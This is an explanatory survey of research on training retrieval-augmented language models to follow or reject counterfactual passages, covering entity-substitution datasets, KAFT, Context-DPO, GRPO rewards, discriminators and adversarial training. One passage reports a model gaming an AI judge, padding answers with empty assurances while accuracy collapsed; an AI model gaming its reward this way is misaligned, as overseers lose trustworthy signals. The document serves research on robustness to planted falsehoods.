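# Whether language models should be trained to follow or reject counterfactual retrieved passages

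## What is a counterfactual passage, and why does its training label matter?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a document collection, and a language model answers a question with those passages in its input. RAG is useful because a collection is easy to update, whereas the facts a model learned in training stay in its weights until it is retrained. These facts are the model's parametric knowledge, or memory for short, and its answer from the question alone is its closed-book answer. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a passage and the model's memory, or between two passages.

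Developers influence what a model does in a conflict mainly through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on pairs of an input x, here a question with one or more passages, and a target y, the answer. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss −log P_θ(y | x), which makes the target more probable given that input. The loss does not depend on whether y is true, so whoever writes the target decides what counts as right. This decision is trivial for most training examples, because the passage, the model's memory and the facts all agree, but it is no longer trivial once someone edits the passage.

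### Swapping the answer

The example used throughout comes from *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022). The question is in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance. In the original text, called the golden passage, ministers of the remaining member states declared the Pact disbanded at a meeting in Hungary on 25 February 1991, so "Hungary" is the original answer. The counterfactual passage is the same text with the country changed to Russia, and "Russia" is called the context answer.

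Researchers usually make such passages by entity substitution, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) turned into a general procedure in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. The procedure changes a question, answer and passage (q, a, c) into (q, a′, c′), leaving the question the same. Software selects questions whose answer is a named entity (a person, date, number, organisation or location), picks a replacement a′, and substitutes it for every occurrence of a in the passage. In the standard version, the replacement is another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so one country replaces another. Longpre and colleagues also tried replacements that made deliberate nonsense, as in a passage where the United Nations, instead of Saint Peter, guards the gates of heaven.

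Li and colleagues instead got their replacements from a language model, Google's T5. They showed it a "game of writing fake answers" with several real and fake pairs, asked it to continue, and threw out fakes that were too long or too close to the real answer. The method scales easily. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 altered examples from two existing question sets and a bank of 76,953 entities. Among other things, they required the new entity to match the old one in type, be roughly similar in length, and not already appear in the passage.

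Automatic swaps sometimes leave signs of editing. Human graders for Longpre and colleagues judged 84% of same-type substitutions grammatical in their context, compared with 98% of the originals. In one passage that Ju and colleagues produced, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", because the software had replaced Chicago everywhere, including in the name of the baseball team. A model could learn to notice such signs without learning anything about false claims in general. The Warsaw Pact sentence is a better test because it has none.

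Whether an altered passage conflicts with memory also depends on the model. If a model never learned where the ministers met, the Russia passage contradicts nothing in its weights. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) notes this complication for questions outside a model's knowledge. Li and colleagues dealt with it in their tests by selecting questions that all five of their pretrained models answered correctly without a passage.

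### Four targets for one input

A developer who has the question and the Russia passage must then write the target. "Russia" is a follow label because it matches the context answer. Li and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues, and Ju and colleagues all use follow labels. "Hungary", the original answer, is a reject label. In *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) make the same swap, classify the result as "counterfactual retrieval noise" and keep the original answer as the target, with a golden passage in the input beside the altered one.

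A developer can also train a model not to choose between the passage and its memory. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) train a single model to give two answers, one from each. In their example, they replace Ukraine with Brazil in a passage about the countries that border Belarus and Romania, and the target gives Brazil as the contextual answer and Ukraine as the parametric one. A fourth possible target is a statement that the sources disagree. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) recommend a neutral summary of the disagreement when retrieved pages contain incompatible opinions or research findings. When one page is wrong, however, their expected response disregards it, so for the Warsaw Pact example the fourth target only makes sense if the system has no good way to tell which source is wrong.

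| Target for the Russia passage | System whose developer would want it |
|---|---|
| "Russia" | A tool for reading documents the user supplies, or a search system whose collection is more current than the model's weights |
| "Hungary" | A general question-answering service whose collection contains errors or planted falsehoods |
| "Passage: Russia. Memory: Hungary." | A system for users who check answers themselves, or for engineers tracing where an answer came from |
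| "The sources disagree about the country." | A research assistant that has several sources and no good ground for choosing between them |

Each row describes a reasonable product, but the input can be identical in all four. Nothing in the Russia passage marks it as altered, and a conflict caused by a false passage can look the same as one caused by the model's outdated memory. Neeman and colleagues mention the question of who is president of the United States. After the president changes, a correct passage contradicts a model trained before the change, and "take the answer from memory" becomes the wrong rule.

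### Faithful to the text, accurate about the world

Context-faithfulness is the degree to which an answer agrees with the supplied text, whether or not that text is true. Factual accuracy is the degree to which the answer agrees with the world. Given the Russia passage, "Russia" is faithful but false, while "Hungary" is accurate but unfaithful. Given the golden passage, "Hungary" is both faithful and accurate, so an evaluator cannot tell whether the model read it or remembered it. Ju and colleagues give this as the reason for altering passages, since only a contradiction can distinguish use of the context from accidental agreement with it.

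It follows that a score on counterfactual passages means little until one knows which answer the evaluator counted as correct. Longpre and colleagues report a memorization ratio,

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is how often the model gives the original answer on an altered passage and p_s how often it gives the substitute. They treat a high ratio as a failure, since the model has ignored what it was supposed to read. Under a reject label the same ratio would measure success. Longpre and colleagues half concede this themselves. When they replaced a number or date with an entity of a textual type, on questions from the training set or close to it, the model returned the original answer at least 83% of the time, and they remark that such behaviour may give some protection against misinformation.

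*When Context Misleads* (2026) scores the same conflict benchmarks by two standards: agreement with the world in its "truth mode", and agreement with the passage when the prompt asks for strict use of the context. Greater faithfulness to the passage does not always help the user. *Task Matters* reports that techniques that increase a model's reliance on the context improve performance on tasks that need only the passage but reduce it on tasks that need stored knowledge.

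### Passages that contain no answer

Li and colleagues define relevance by logical entailment. A passage is relevant if it implies an answer to the question and irrelevant if it does not, even if it is on topic. The Russia passage is therefore relevant, while a passage that lists the Warsaw Pact's member states, including Hungary, is irrelevant because it doesn't answer where the ministers met. Fang and colleagues use "relevant" differently, which can confuse readers of the other paper. Their "relevant retrieval noise" is text on the right topic without the answer, which Li and colleagues would call irrelevant. They also classify the counterfactual passage as a kind of noise, whereas Li and colleagues count it as relevant context.

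Disagreement over labels mostly disappears when the passage contains no answer. Li and colleagues use the model's own closed-book answer as the target. Neeman and colleagues train the model to give two answers, with "unanswerable" as the answer from the passage and the original answer as the one from memory. Fang and colleagues keep the original answer, which is supported by the golden passage in the same input. None of the three teams trains the model to take an answer from a passage that doesn't contain one.

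Counterfactual passages, which give a wrong answer that fits the question, also hurt a model's answers more than off-topic passages do. In tests by Fang and colleagues, Llama 2 70B reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 71.4 with only a golden passage in its input. Adding an off-topic passage lowered the score by 1.4 points, while adding a counterfactual one lowered it by 7.5.

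Training on altered passages can nonetheless help a model handle irrelevant ones. Neeman and colleagues fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 to abstain whenever the passage was empty or random. The model abstained on 28% of random passages when its training set had no altered passages, and on 99% when the set included altered passages with follow labels. This is probably because a model can often answer ordinary examples from memory, but has to find the answer in the text when an altered passage has a follow label. Once it has learned to look there, it can probably also detect when the answer is missing.

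### What the label teaches about passages nobody altered

Passages with a swapped entity are a training device, and a deployed system will seldom encounter one. Even ordinary misinformation may be uncommon near the top of search results. For 458 queries sent to Google Search, annotators working with Cattan and colleagues found only five conflicts caused by misinformation. The queries were chosen partly because they were prone to conflict, so this count does not estimate how often misinformation appears in ordinary searches. Still, in practice a training label mostly affects how a model handles ordinary passages, and there is decent evidence that this effect is real.

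Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and then repeated the training with altered passages and follow labels mixed in. The memorization ratio on altered versions of the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. With unaltered passages, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on test questions whose answers never occurred in training, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on questions about news articles. It fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions themselves, where a memorised answer is correct. These changes are consistent with a general shift from memory towards the passage, which should improve accuracy where memory is poor and reduce it where memory is good.

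Training can also make a model rely less on retrieved passages, even when none of them are counterfactual, because a target that cannot be derived from the passage rewards the model for answering without it. Li and colleagues trained models on ordinary data in which many retrieved passages did not support the target, then tested them on altered passages. When the target was always the dataset's answer, whether or not the passage was relevant, Google's PaLM 62B gave the altered passage's answer in 15% of the tests. This rose to 33% when they filtered the passages more strictly and used the model's closed-book answer as the target for irrelevant ones, and to 52% when they also dropped TriviaQA, the question set with the least reliable passages. Dropping TriviaQA also removed training data, so the reduction in noise may not explain all of that last increase.

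The effects of reject labels can spread in the same way. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions in four versions: with no added context, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. Misleading hints still affect strong models, and GPT-5.5's accuracy dropped from 96.0% to 86.1% when it was given them. But when the researchers trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B to prefer the true answer using only the misleading versions, it learned to discount correct hints too, so its accuracy rose slightly with misleading hints and collapsed with correct ones.

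Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a mistaken user, offers a parallel. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned to resist users' wrong suggestions accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of correct suggestions on questions they had first answered wrongly. Training models to reject counterfactual passages is one-sided in the same way, though a user's suggestion differs from a retrieved passage.

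Including examples of both kinds may not be enough to avoid the problem. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions that came with a false premise to be taken as given. In a third of the examples, the premise was irrelevant to the question and the correct target ignored it. The models quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise, and never did well on the examples with irrelevant premises. But when Yamin and colleagues mixed the same kind of example into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question.

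Training also affects how a model treats altered passages when the training data contains none. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama, Mistral and Pythia models relied more on the context early in ordinary instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to carry out requests, and then less as the tuning went on. It traces the decline to properties of the tuning data. If a developer never writes a label for the Russia passage, the model will still answer "Russia" or "Hungary", but the developer won't have chosen the rule it follows.

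## How are models trained to follow counterfactual passages?

Around 2021, developers of question-answering systems expected the reader, the model that answers from the retrieved passage, to give a newer answer when it got a newer passage. Longpre and colleagues tested this by altering passages and found that readers often ignored the change. To fix this, they trained readers on altered passages with follow labels, which treat the answer in the passage (the context answer) as correct. Later methods keep this label, but some train the model to imitate the context answer, while others train it to prefer that answer over another response or make a reward depend on it.

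### Substitution as a remedy

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question, then tested it on golden passages and on copies in which the answer had been replaced. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly from the golden passage, so a hard question could not explain a failure on the altered copy. The model seldom gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It returned the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so in up to 75%. Many other answers matched neither version. For example, when a passage was altered to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", the model answered "the oiled bird".

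Larger readers relied more on memory. Across four sizes of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the memorization ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers had occurred in training. Poor retrieval during training also raised the ratio. Training on golden passages nearly eliminated the reliance on memory, but finding one for every question is expensive.

The team also tested readers that can only copy a span of text from the passage. As expected, their memorization ratio was negligible. But on at least 15% of the altered passages, and on 27% for NewsQA, they gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute, although they had answered the same questions correctly before the alteration. A reader that doesn't answer from memory can therefore still misread the passage.

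To correct ordinary readers, the researchers took every retrieved passage that contained the dataset's answer and added a copy with a substituted answer and a follow label. These copies amounted to 25% of the original training set. The training had other effects besides those described in the previous section. The memorization ratio on test questions whose answers also occurred in training fell from 27.1% to 1.9%, and accuracy with unaltered passages rose slightly, from 62.7% to 64.2%.

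Suppose the training set contains a question twice, once with the golden passage and once with an altered copy that supports a different answer. A reader that uses only the question can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A reader that also uses the passage can bring the loss close to zero. The extra examples therefore discourage the reader from memorising answers to questions that appear in both versions.

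Counterfactual examples don't teach the reader model what to do when the passage lacks the answer. Longpre and colleagues left such passages in the training set with the dataset's answer as the target, so part of the data still trained the model to answer from memory.

### Knowledge-aware fine-tuning

Li and colleagues set out to teach both behaviours at once: use the passage when it answers the question, and ignore it when it does not. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), follows a fixed order of priority:

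relevant context > the model's memory > irrelevant context.

Let M be the pretrained model, M′ the fine-tuned one, q the question and c the passage. Writing a_c for the answer that the passage supports, the goal is

M′(c + q) = a_c if c is relevant,

M′(c + q) = M(q) if c is irrelevant.

The plus sign means that the passage and the question go into the input together. The truth of a_c plays no part in the rule, so an altered passage ranks as high as a golden one. The model also gets no signal telling it whether a passage is relevant. It has to work this out from the text, and its target includes a short tag that states the verdict. For the Warsaw Pact question, the four kinds of training example look like this:

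| Passage in the input | Target |
|---|---|
| Golden passage (Hungary) | "Hungary (from context)" |
| Counterfactual passage (Russia) | "Russia (from context)" |
| Passage that does not answer the question | The model's closed-book answer, "(irrelevant context)" |
| No passage | The model's closed-book answer, "(empty context)" |

Before training, the researchers find out each model's closed-book answers, the ones it gives from memory. They prompt it with example questions, some paired with correct answers and some with "I don't know" or a question mark, so that it will abstain when it doesn't know. Since the answers differ between models, each model needs its own training set. KAFT uses some wrong closed-book answers as targets, but its sampling weights strongly favour correct ones, so it teaches the model to fall back on memory mostly where its memory is right. For example, among the randomly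 drawn irrelevant passages for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, examples with a correct closed-book answer have a weight of 0.33 and those with a wrong one 0.03.

Based on the published mixture weights, only about one training example in twenty contains a counterfactual passage, whose fake answer comes from T5.

Li and colleagues measure controllability and robustness. Controllability is the share of counterfactual passages for which the output contains more than 80% of the words in the passage's answer, excluding very common words. For robustness, they use on-topic SQuAD passages that human annotators had marked as not answering the question. The model succeeds if fewer than half the words in its output occur in the passage, which indicates that it did not take its answer from there. The robustness measure does not depend on whether the answer is true, so a model can pass by giving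 a false answer from memory.

KAFT is mainly compared with "noisy" fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the dataset's answer whether or not the passage supports it. On Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, KAFT made controllability 24 times as high as noisy fine-tuning did and robustness 6 times as high, with similar accuracy on ordinary passages. Since no score can exceed 100%, the noisily tuned model must have followed at most about 4% of the counterfactual passages, which partly explains the 24-fold difference. KAFT's robustness was 1.6 times that of the pretrained PaLM.

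In one example, the question is which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in, and the altered passage describes Waters reuniting with "The Rolling Stones" bandmates Mason, Wright and Gilmour. The KAFT version of T5 answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)", while the pretrained and noisily tuned versions answered "Pink Floyd".

Controllability fell when the researchers reduced the share of counterfactual examples, and robustness fell when they reduced the share of irrelevant passages. Adding counterfactual examples lowered robustness only slightly. The cleaner training data described earlier also improved controllability, but by less.

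Training a model to answer "Russia" when a passage supports it might also teach the model to give that answer without the passage. To check this, the team asked the tuned models TriviaQA questions from the training set, with no passage, and counted how often the answer matched the false one used in training. For PaLM 540B, the rate was 0.6% before KAFT and 0.7% after. T5 XL had the largest increase, from 6.1% to 7.2%. The rates were above zero before training, presumably because a model's wrong answer sometimes happens to match a plausible false one.

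Two features of the method probably explain this result. The passage already determines the target answer, so the model gains little by storing the false fact in its weights. KAFT also includes questions with no passage, where the target is the answer the model gave before fine-tuning. Training only on counterfactual passages would leave out these questions, and the check doesn't show that it would be equally harmless.

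### Preferring the passage to the truth

The training targets described so far give the model one answer to imitate. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the model two responses to the same input and trains it to prefer the false one, which follows the passage, over the true one.

The training data comes from ConFiQA, a benchmark the researchers built from Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as triples such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). They chose facts about popular entities because models were likely to know them, had GPT-4 write a true description of each entity, and then swapped the relevant names. Some questions need one fact and others need a chain of two to four. One example is the question of who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the altered passage, Moore is an American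 citizen and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The preferred response uses both false claims to reach "Željko Komšić", and the dispreferred response uses the real facts to reach "Charles III". These chains are harder to follow than a single altered fact, because a model that accepts only the first false claim would answer with the real American president.

Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO). Let x be the passage and question, y_w the preferred response and y_l the dispreferred one. With π_θ for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy of the starting model, the loss for one pair is

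L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the objective keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the other one. If a developer swapped y_w and y_l, the same passages and formula would train the model to reject the passages.

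The table gives the percentage of context answers before and after training.

| Model | One altered fact | Chain with every fact altered | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 38.8 → 52.7 | 50.8 → 88.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 21.7 → 48.9 | 60.7 → 98.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 14.1 → 46.7 | 54.5 → 94.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 10.0 → 54.9 | 54.8 → 92.5 |

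ConFiQA scoring is strict. A response fails if it denies the context answer or also mentions the original one, so a model that pointed out the disagreement would get no credit. This may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 12.1% with one altered fact, far below the much weaker Llama 2. Natural Questions scoring is more lenient, since responses that name both answers also count as correct.

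The training also helped models follow false premises in a user's instructions. In MQuAKE, a set of questions with edited facts, a prompt might state that Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada and ask for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen. The expected answer is "Ottawa". The training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MQuAKE from 56.8% to 71.3% when the prompt included one worked example.

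Bi and colleagues also conclude that greater faithfulness did not harm factual accuracy, because scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, moved by about two percentage points at most. But TruthfulQA questions come without a passage. The scores show that the model's knowledge survives training, which agrees with the memorisation check for KAFT. They don't show that the model still uses this knowledge when a passage is false, and the training is designed to stop it from doing so. With one altered fact, the share of Llama 3's responses that contained the true answer fell from 44.3% to 12.7%.

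Preference pairs may not be necessary. Bi and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses barely helped, raising Llama 3's score with one altered fact from 35.8% to 36.9%. They argue that imitation fails to teach the general aim of following the context. However, Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues obtained large effects with ordinary targets, which counts against this explanation. So do the later results of Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, where ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ConFiQA from 58.2% to 70.3%, compared with 72.9% for Context-DPO. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore have failed in Bi and colleagues' paper because of their particular setup.

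The same comparison suggests that the skill may not transfer far. FaithEval is a multiple-choice test in which the false claim can be part of a longer invented account. One item asks what happens when a planet rotates faster after a meteorite impact, and its passage describes a fictional planet whose gravity became stronger. Context-DPO lowered Llama 3's accuracy on FaithEval from 52.0% to 37.5%. On ordinary retrieval questions, its accuracy barely changed, from 44.8% to 43.8%, while the ordinarily fine-tuned version scored only 21.0%. Perhaps the models learned a habit suited to short answers and swapped names rather than a general readiness to use the passage.

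### Rewarding the context answer

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is trained on their scores. Si and colleagues use GRPO, in which the model generates a group of answers to each question and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable. With the Russia passage, an answer of "Russia" would get an accuracy reward of 1 and "Hungary" a reward of 0. If two out of eight answers were "Russia", the average would be 0.25, so those two would be 0.75 above it and the other six 0.25 below. If all eight were "Hungary", they would all get the same accuracy reward, and the model would learn nothing from it about this passage. Imitation targets avoid this problem because they supply the context answer even if the model would never have produced it.

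The CANOE system trains models on four kinds of task, one of which uses counterfactual passages. The others use passages that state the answer plainly, passages that require several steps of reasoning, and mixtures of passages where only some are useful. The researchers collected about 30,000 Wikidata triples and had GPT-4o write questions and passages from them, which produced 10,000 training examples.

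In early experiments, rewarding only short correct answers led the model to copy bits of the passage and lose the ability to write longer responses. Si and colleagues therefore ask the model for a long answer followed by a short one. To score the long answer, they put it in place of the passage, ask the question again, and give a reward if the model can still reach the right short answer. They also reward the model for using the required format. They report a 22.6% improvement in the overall score of Llama 3 8B across 11 tasks, and their trained models outscored GPT-4o on average. That gain reflects all four kinds of task, so we can't tell from it how much the counterfactual passages contributed.

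A developer can also train a model without a stored answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) have a second model, or the model itself, judge each response by answering a general question about it. The reward is the log probability the judge gives the desired verdict, such as "Yes". To train faithfulness, they ask the judge whether the passage supports the answer, regardless of whether the answer seems factually correct. This instruction serves as a follow label, and it applies to unaltered passages. They found that the training improved faithfulness, including on a different kind of dataset.

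A model can learn to fool such a judge. In a longer experiment with school mathematics, the judge assessed whether answers were correct. The model's rewards eventually kept rising while its accuracy collapsed, and its solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four judges did not prevent this, but showing the judge the true answer for 1% of the questions largely did. If the same holds for faithfulness, a small number of altered passages with known context answers might be enough to prevent a model from fooling the judge, and entity substitution produces these easily.

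### Producing altered passages in bulk

Ju and colleagues built the *Faithfulness-QA* dataset to supply follow labels at scale. After each substitution, their software runs six automatic checks. The process needs no human annotators and takes about five and a half hours on an ordinary processor. About 57% of the 174,640 source questions yielded an altered example. Most of the rejected questions had answers, such as descriptive phrases and common nouns, that the software didn't recognise as named entities. The dataset therefore covers people, places and dates well, but has almost no coverage of explanations or arguments.

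The quality control is weaker than the reported 100% pass rate suggests. The audit covered 200 examples, all from the half of the dataset based on SQuAD. It checked that the new entity was present, the old one was gone, the text had changed, and its length was reasonable. A passage containing "Amritsar, Illinois" would pass all of these checks. Another printed example, from the TriviaQA half, has "Sri Lanka" as its follow label for a question about which island group uses the rufiyaa, but the supposedly altered passage still names the Maldives. If the dataset contains the example as printed, neither the passage nor the facts support the label. The software also leaves pronouns and abbreviations unchanged, so a passage can refer to its new subject with the old subject's pronoun.

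Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the dataset, so its effect on faithfulness is unknown. Its size doesn't guarantee that it is useful either, since counterfactual passages made up only about 5% of the training examples in KAFT.

A language model can edit a passage more carefully than a find-and-replace program. *COFFEQA* (2026) prompts a model to change the original answer and any references that depend on it grammatically, and to leave everything else unchanged. This should prevent mismatched pronouns, but it would probably leave "Illinois" in the passage about David Soul, because the state's name doesn't depend grammatically on the city's.

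Si and colleagues avoid leftovers of this kind by having GPT-4o write the whole passage around the false fact. But the model writing the passage also has memorised knowledge. Bi and colleagues were concerned that it would lead the model to ignore or contradict a false fact, so they generated true passages and edited them afterwards. A model trained on passages from only one of these procedures may learn to recognise that procedure's typical flaw.

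### Misreading the passage

Suppose the Warsaw Pact passage also mentioned a later meeting in Poland. A model that answered "Poland" would have stopped relying on memory but still failed to follow the passage. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues found in *FaithfulRAG* (2025) that methods for increasing faithfulness can make this kind of mistake more common.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B altered passages from two question sets, SQuAD and MuSiQue, and compared its answers with those it gave without a passage. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the one in the altered passage. If the model gave the same wrong answer with and without the passage, they counted it as an over-confidence error, since the model had apparently ignored the passage. If it switched to a different wrong answer found in the passage, they counted it as an incorrect match, which is a misreading of the passage rather than belief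 in a false claim.

Some methods do not require fine-tuning. One is a prompt that attributes the passage to a person called Bob and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion. Another, context-aware decoding, compares the model's word probabilities with and without the passage and amplifies the difference. On MuSiQue, context-aware decoding reduced over-confidence errors from 13.6% to 8.8% of answers and total errors from 32.1% to 27.4%, but increased incorrect matches from 5.2% to 10.8%. COIECD, a more aggressive decoding method, reduced over-confidence errors to 5.7% but increased incorrect matches to 17.7%.

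Context-aware decoding also lowered the model's accuracy on golden (unaltered) SQuAD passages, but by less, from 95.2% to 91.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misreadings to suppressing the model's memory, which they think weakens its ability to evaluate and reconcile what it reads. Another possible cause is that favouring text from the passage makes every name in it more likely, including the wrong ones.

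This experiment doesn't measure the harm from training on follow labels. ChatQA-2.0, a Llama model fine-tuned for answering from documents, showed the opposite pattern on MuSiQue, with 21.9% over-confidence errors and only 1.6% incorrect matches. Still, the training studies show signs of a similar problem. The span-copying readers of 2021 misread altered passages even though they could not answer from memory, and when Si and colleagues trained models with a simple accuracy reward, the models began to copy text. A score that reports only how often a model stops giving the original answer would not capture these errors.

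Zhang and colleagues propose making the model's memory explicit instead of suppressing it. Their system first has the model write down what it knows about the question and extract individual facts from this. It then finds the parts of the passage most similar to those facts, drafts an answer from them, and checks whether the draft needs support from the rest of the passage. Total errors on MuSiQue fell to 21.4%. Incorrect matches on MuSiQue were still slightly above the default model's rate, at 6.0% compared with 5.2%, but on SQuAD they fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. Simply asking the model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on MuSiQue's altered passages from 67.8% to 52.7%. According to the researchers, reasoning made the model distrust passages that conflicted with what it knew.

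## How are models trained to reject counterfactual passages?

A developer whose collection contains errors needs a model that can read the Russia passage and still answer "Hungary". The dataset already supplies the original answer as a training target, but it is less obvious how a model can learn to produce such answers for new questions. A model trained to follow the passage can find the target in it, whereas a model trained to reject it has to detect that the passage is wrong and then get the answer from somewhere else. Training methods differ in how much they help with each step.

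### Flagging the altered passages

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) started from Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a reader that encodes each retrieved passage separately, together with the question, then generates one answer from all the encodings. They altered some of the passages by entity substitution and trained the model to still give the dataset's answer. They also added a discriminator, a one-layer classifier that predicts from a single passage's encoding whether that passage was altered.

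The reader and the discriminator train together on the sum of three losses:

L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra.

L_qa is the usual loss on the answer, and L_bce penalises the discriminator for misclassifying individual passages as altered or unaltered. Most passages are unaltered, so the discriminator could keep L_bce fairly low by labelling nearly all of them unaltered. L_contra counters this by rewarding the discriminator for scoring a question's altered passages above its unaltered ones. Because the discriminator shares its encoder with the reader, the encodings should come to indicate which passages are altered, and the reader can use this information when it generates an answer.

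In the prompted version, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to identify the altered passages, ignore them and then answer. They also tested adding the FiD discriminator's predictions to the prompt. The table shows exact match (the percentage of answers identical to the dataset's) on Natural Questions, with five passages per question.

| Passages altered | FiD | FiD with discriminator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 told to find altered passages | GPT-3.5 given the discriminator's verdicts |
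|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.2 | 53.2 | 54.2 | 56.3 |
| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 38.4 | 41.6 |
| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 | 24.2 | 26.8 | 28.6 |

The discriminator helps, but FiD still loses over 40% of its accuracy when 35% of the passages are false. In a sample the researchers inspected, fewer than half of the retrieved passages could be altered, presumably because the others didn't contain the answer. Altering 35% of all passages therefore makes most of the passages that contain the answer false. GPT-3.5 scored higher with no passages (36.8) than it did in this setting.

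When a quarter of the passages were altered, 96% of the passages the discriminator flagged were false, but it missed about 35% of the false ones. GPT-3.5's own flags were right only 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for flagging passages at random. This explains why the prompted version gained so little.

Hong and colleagues worried that entity swaps were too easy to spot. One altered passage says "Patrick Denham" founded Victoria's Secret but still mentions "his wife Gaye Raymond". They found mismatches like this in 27.5% of the swapped passages they checked. They therefore had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the passages for the training set and GPT-4 rewrite those for the test set. The GPT-4 passages they sampled had no such mismatches, and GPT-4's rewrites misled GPT-3.5 more than entity swaps did. With 35% of passages altered, GPT-3.5 scored 16.0 on the rewrites, compared with 22.7 on entity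 swaps for the same questions.

A model can evidently detect a false passage and still fail to find the right answer. A discriminator trained on the GPT-3.5-turbo rewrites still detected 63% of GPT-4's false passages when a quarter of the passages were altered, and 97% of the passages it flagged were false. But FiD's average score on Natural Questions rose by only 1.3 points, compared with 4.7 points for passages with swapped entities.

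### Keeping a golden passage in the input

Fang and colleagues make the second step easier by always supplying a golden passage. Their method, retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training (RAAT), uses four versions of each question. One version has only the golden passage, and the other three each add a different kind of noise: an off-topic passage, an on-topic passage that lacks the answer, or a counterfactual passage. The target is the original answer in all four. The researchers make the counterfactual passage by replacing the answer in a golden passage, and they use only questions for which the search returned at least two golden passages.

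At each step, RAAT computes the loss on the original answer for all four versions of the input and trains on the largest loss, L_max. It adds a penalty of 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)², where L_min is the smallest loss, to discourage the model from handling one version much worse than another. RAAT also trains a small classifier to recognise which version the model has received, and adds the classifier's loss to the total.

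The table shows exact match for Llama 2 7B. The middle rows are simpler training methods that the researchers used for comparison.

| Training | Golden passage only | Golden and counterfactual passage | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 38.4 | 13.4 |
| Golden passages only | 74.0 | 65.4 | 8.6 |
| All noise types | 80.2 | 79.2 | 0.9 |
| RAAT | 83.1 | 82.1 | 1.0 |

Training on golden passages, with no altered passages, raised the score with a counterfactual passage by 27 points. The score without any counterfactual passage also rose by 22 points, so most of the gain has little to do with rejecting falsehoods. The model probably learned to give short answers in the dataset's format.

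The last column is a better measure of resistance to the false passage. Including all the noise types in training was enough to reduce the drop to about one point. RAAT's more elaborate objective did not reduce it further, though it raised accuracy overall. Removing the classifier from RAAT lowered the score with a counterfactual passage present by 0.9 points. Removing the penalty raised that score to 82.8 but lowered the score with off-topic passages by 2.9 points.

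In RAAT training, the input always contains the right answer, and the model only has to choose the passage that includes it. RAAT therefore never trains a model to answer "Hungary" from the Russia passage alone.

### When every passage is false

*RbFT* (Tu, Su et al., 2025) removes that guarantee. It uses Llama 3.2 3B to generate a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, then to rewrite the retrieved passages, replacing everything related to the right answer with material about the wrong one. For the Warsaw Pact question, every rewritten passage would place the meeting in the same wrong country.

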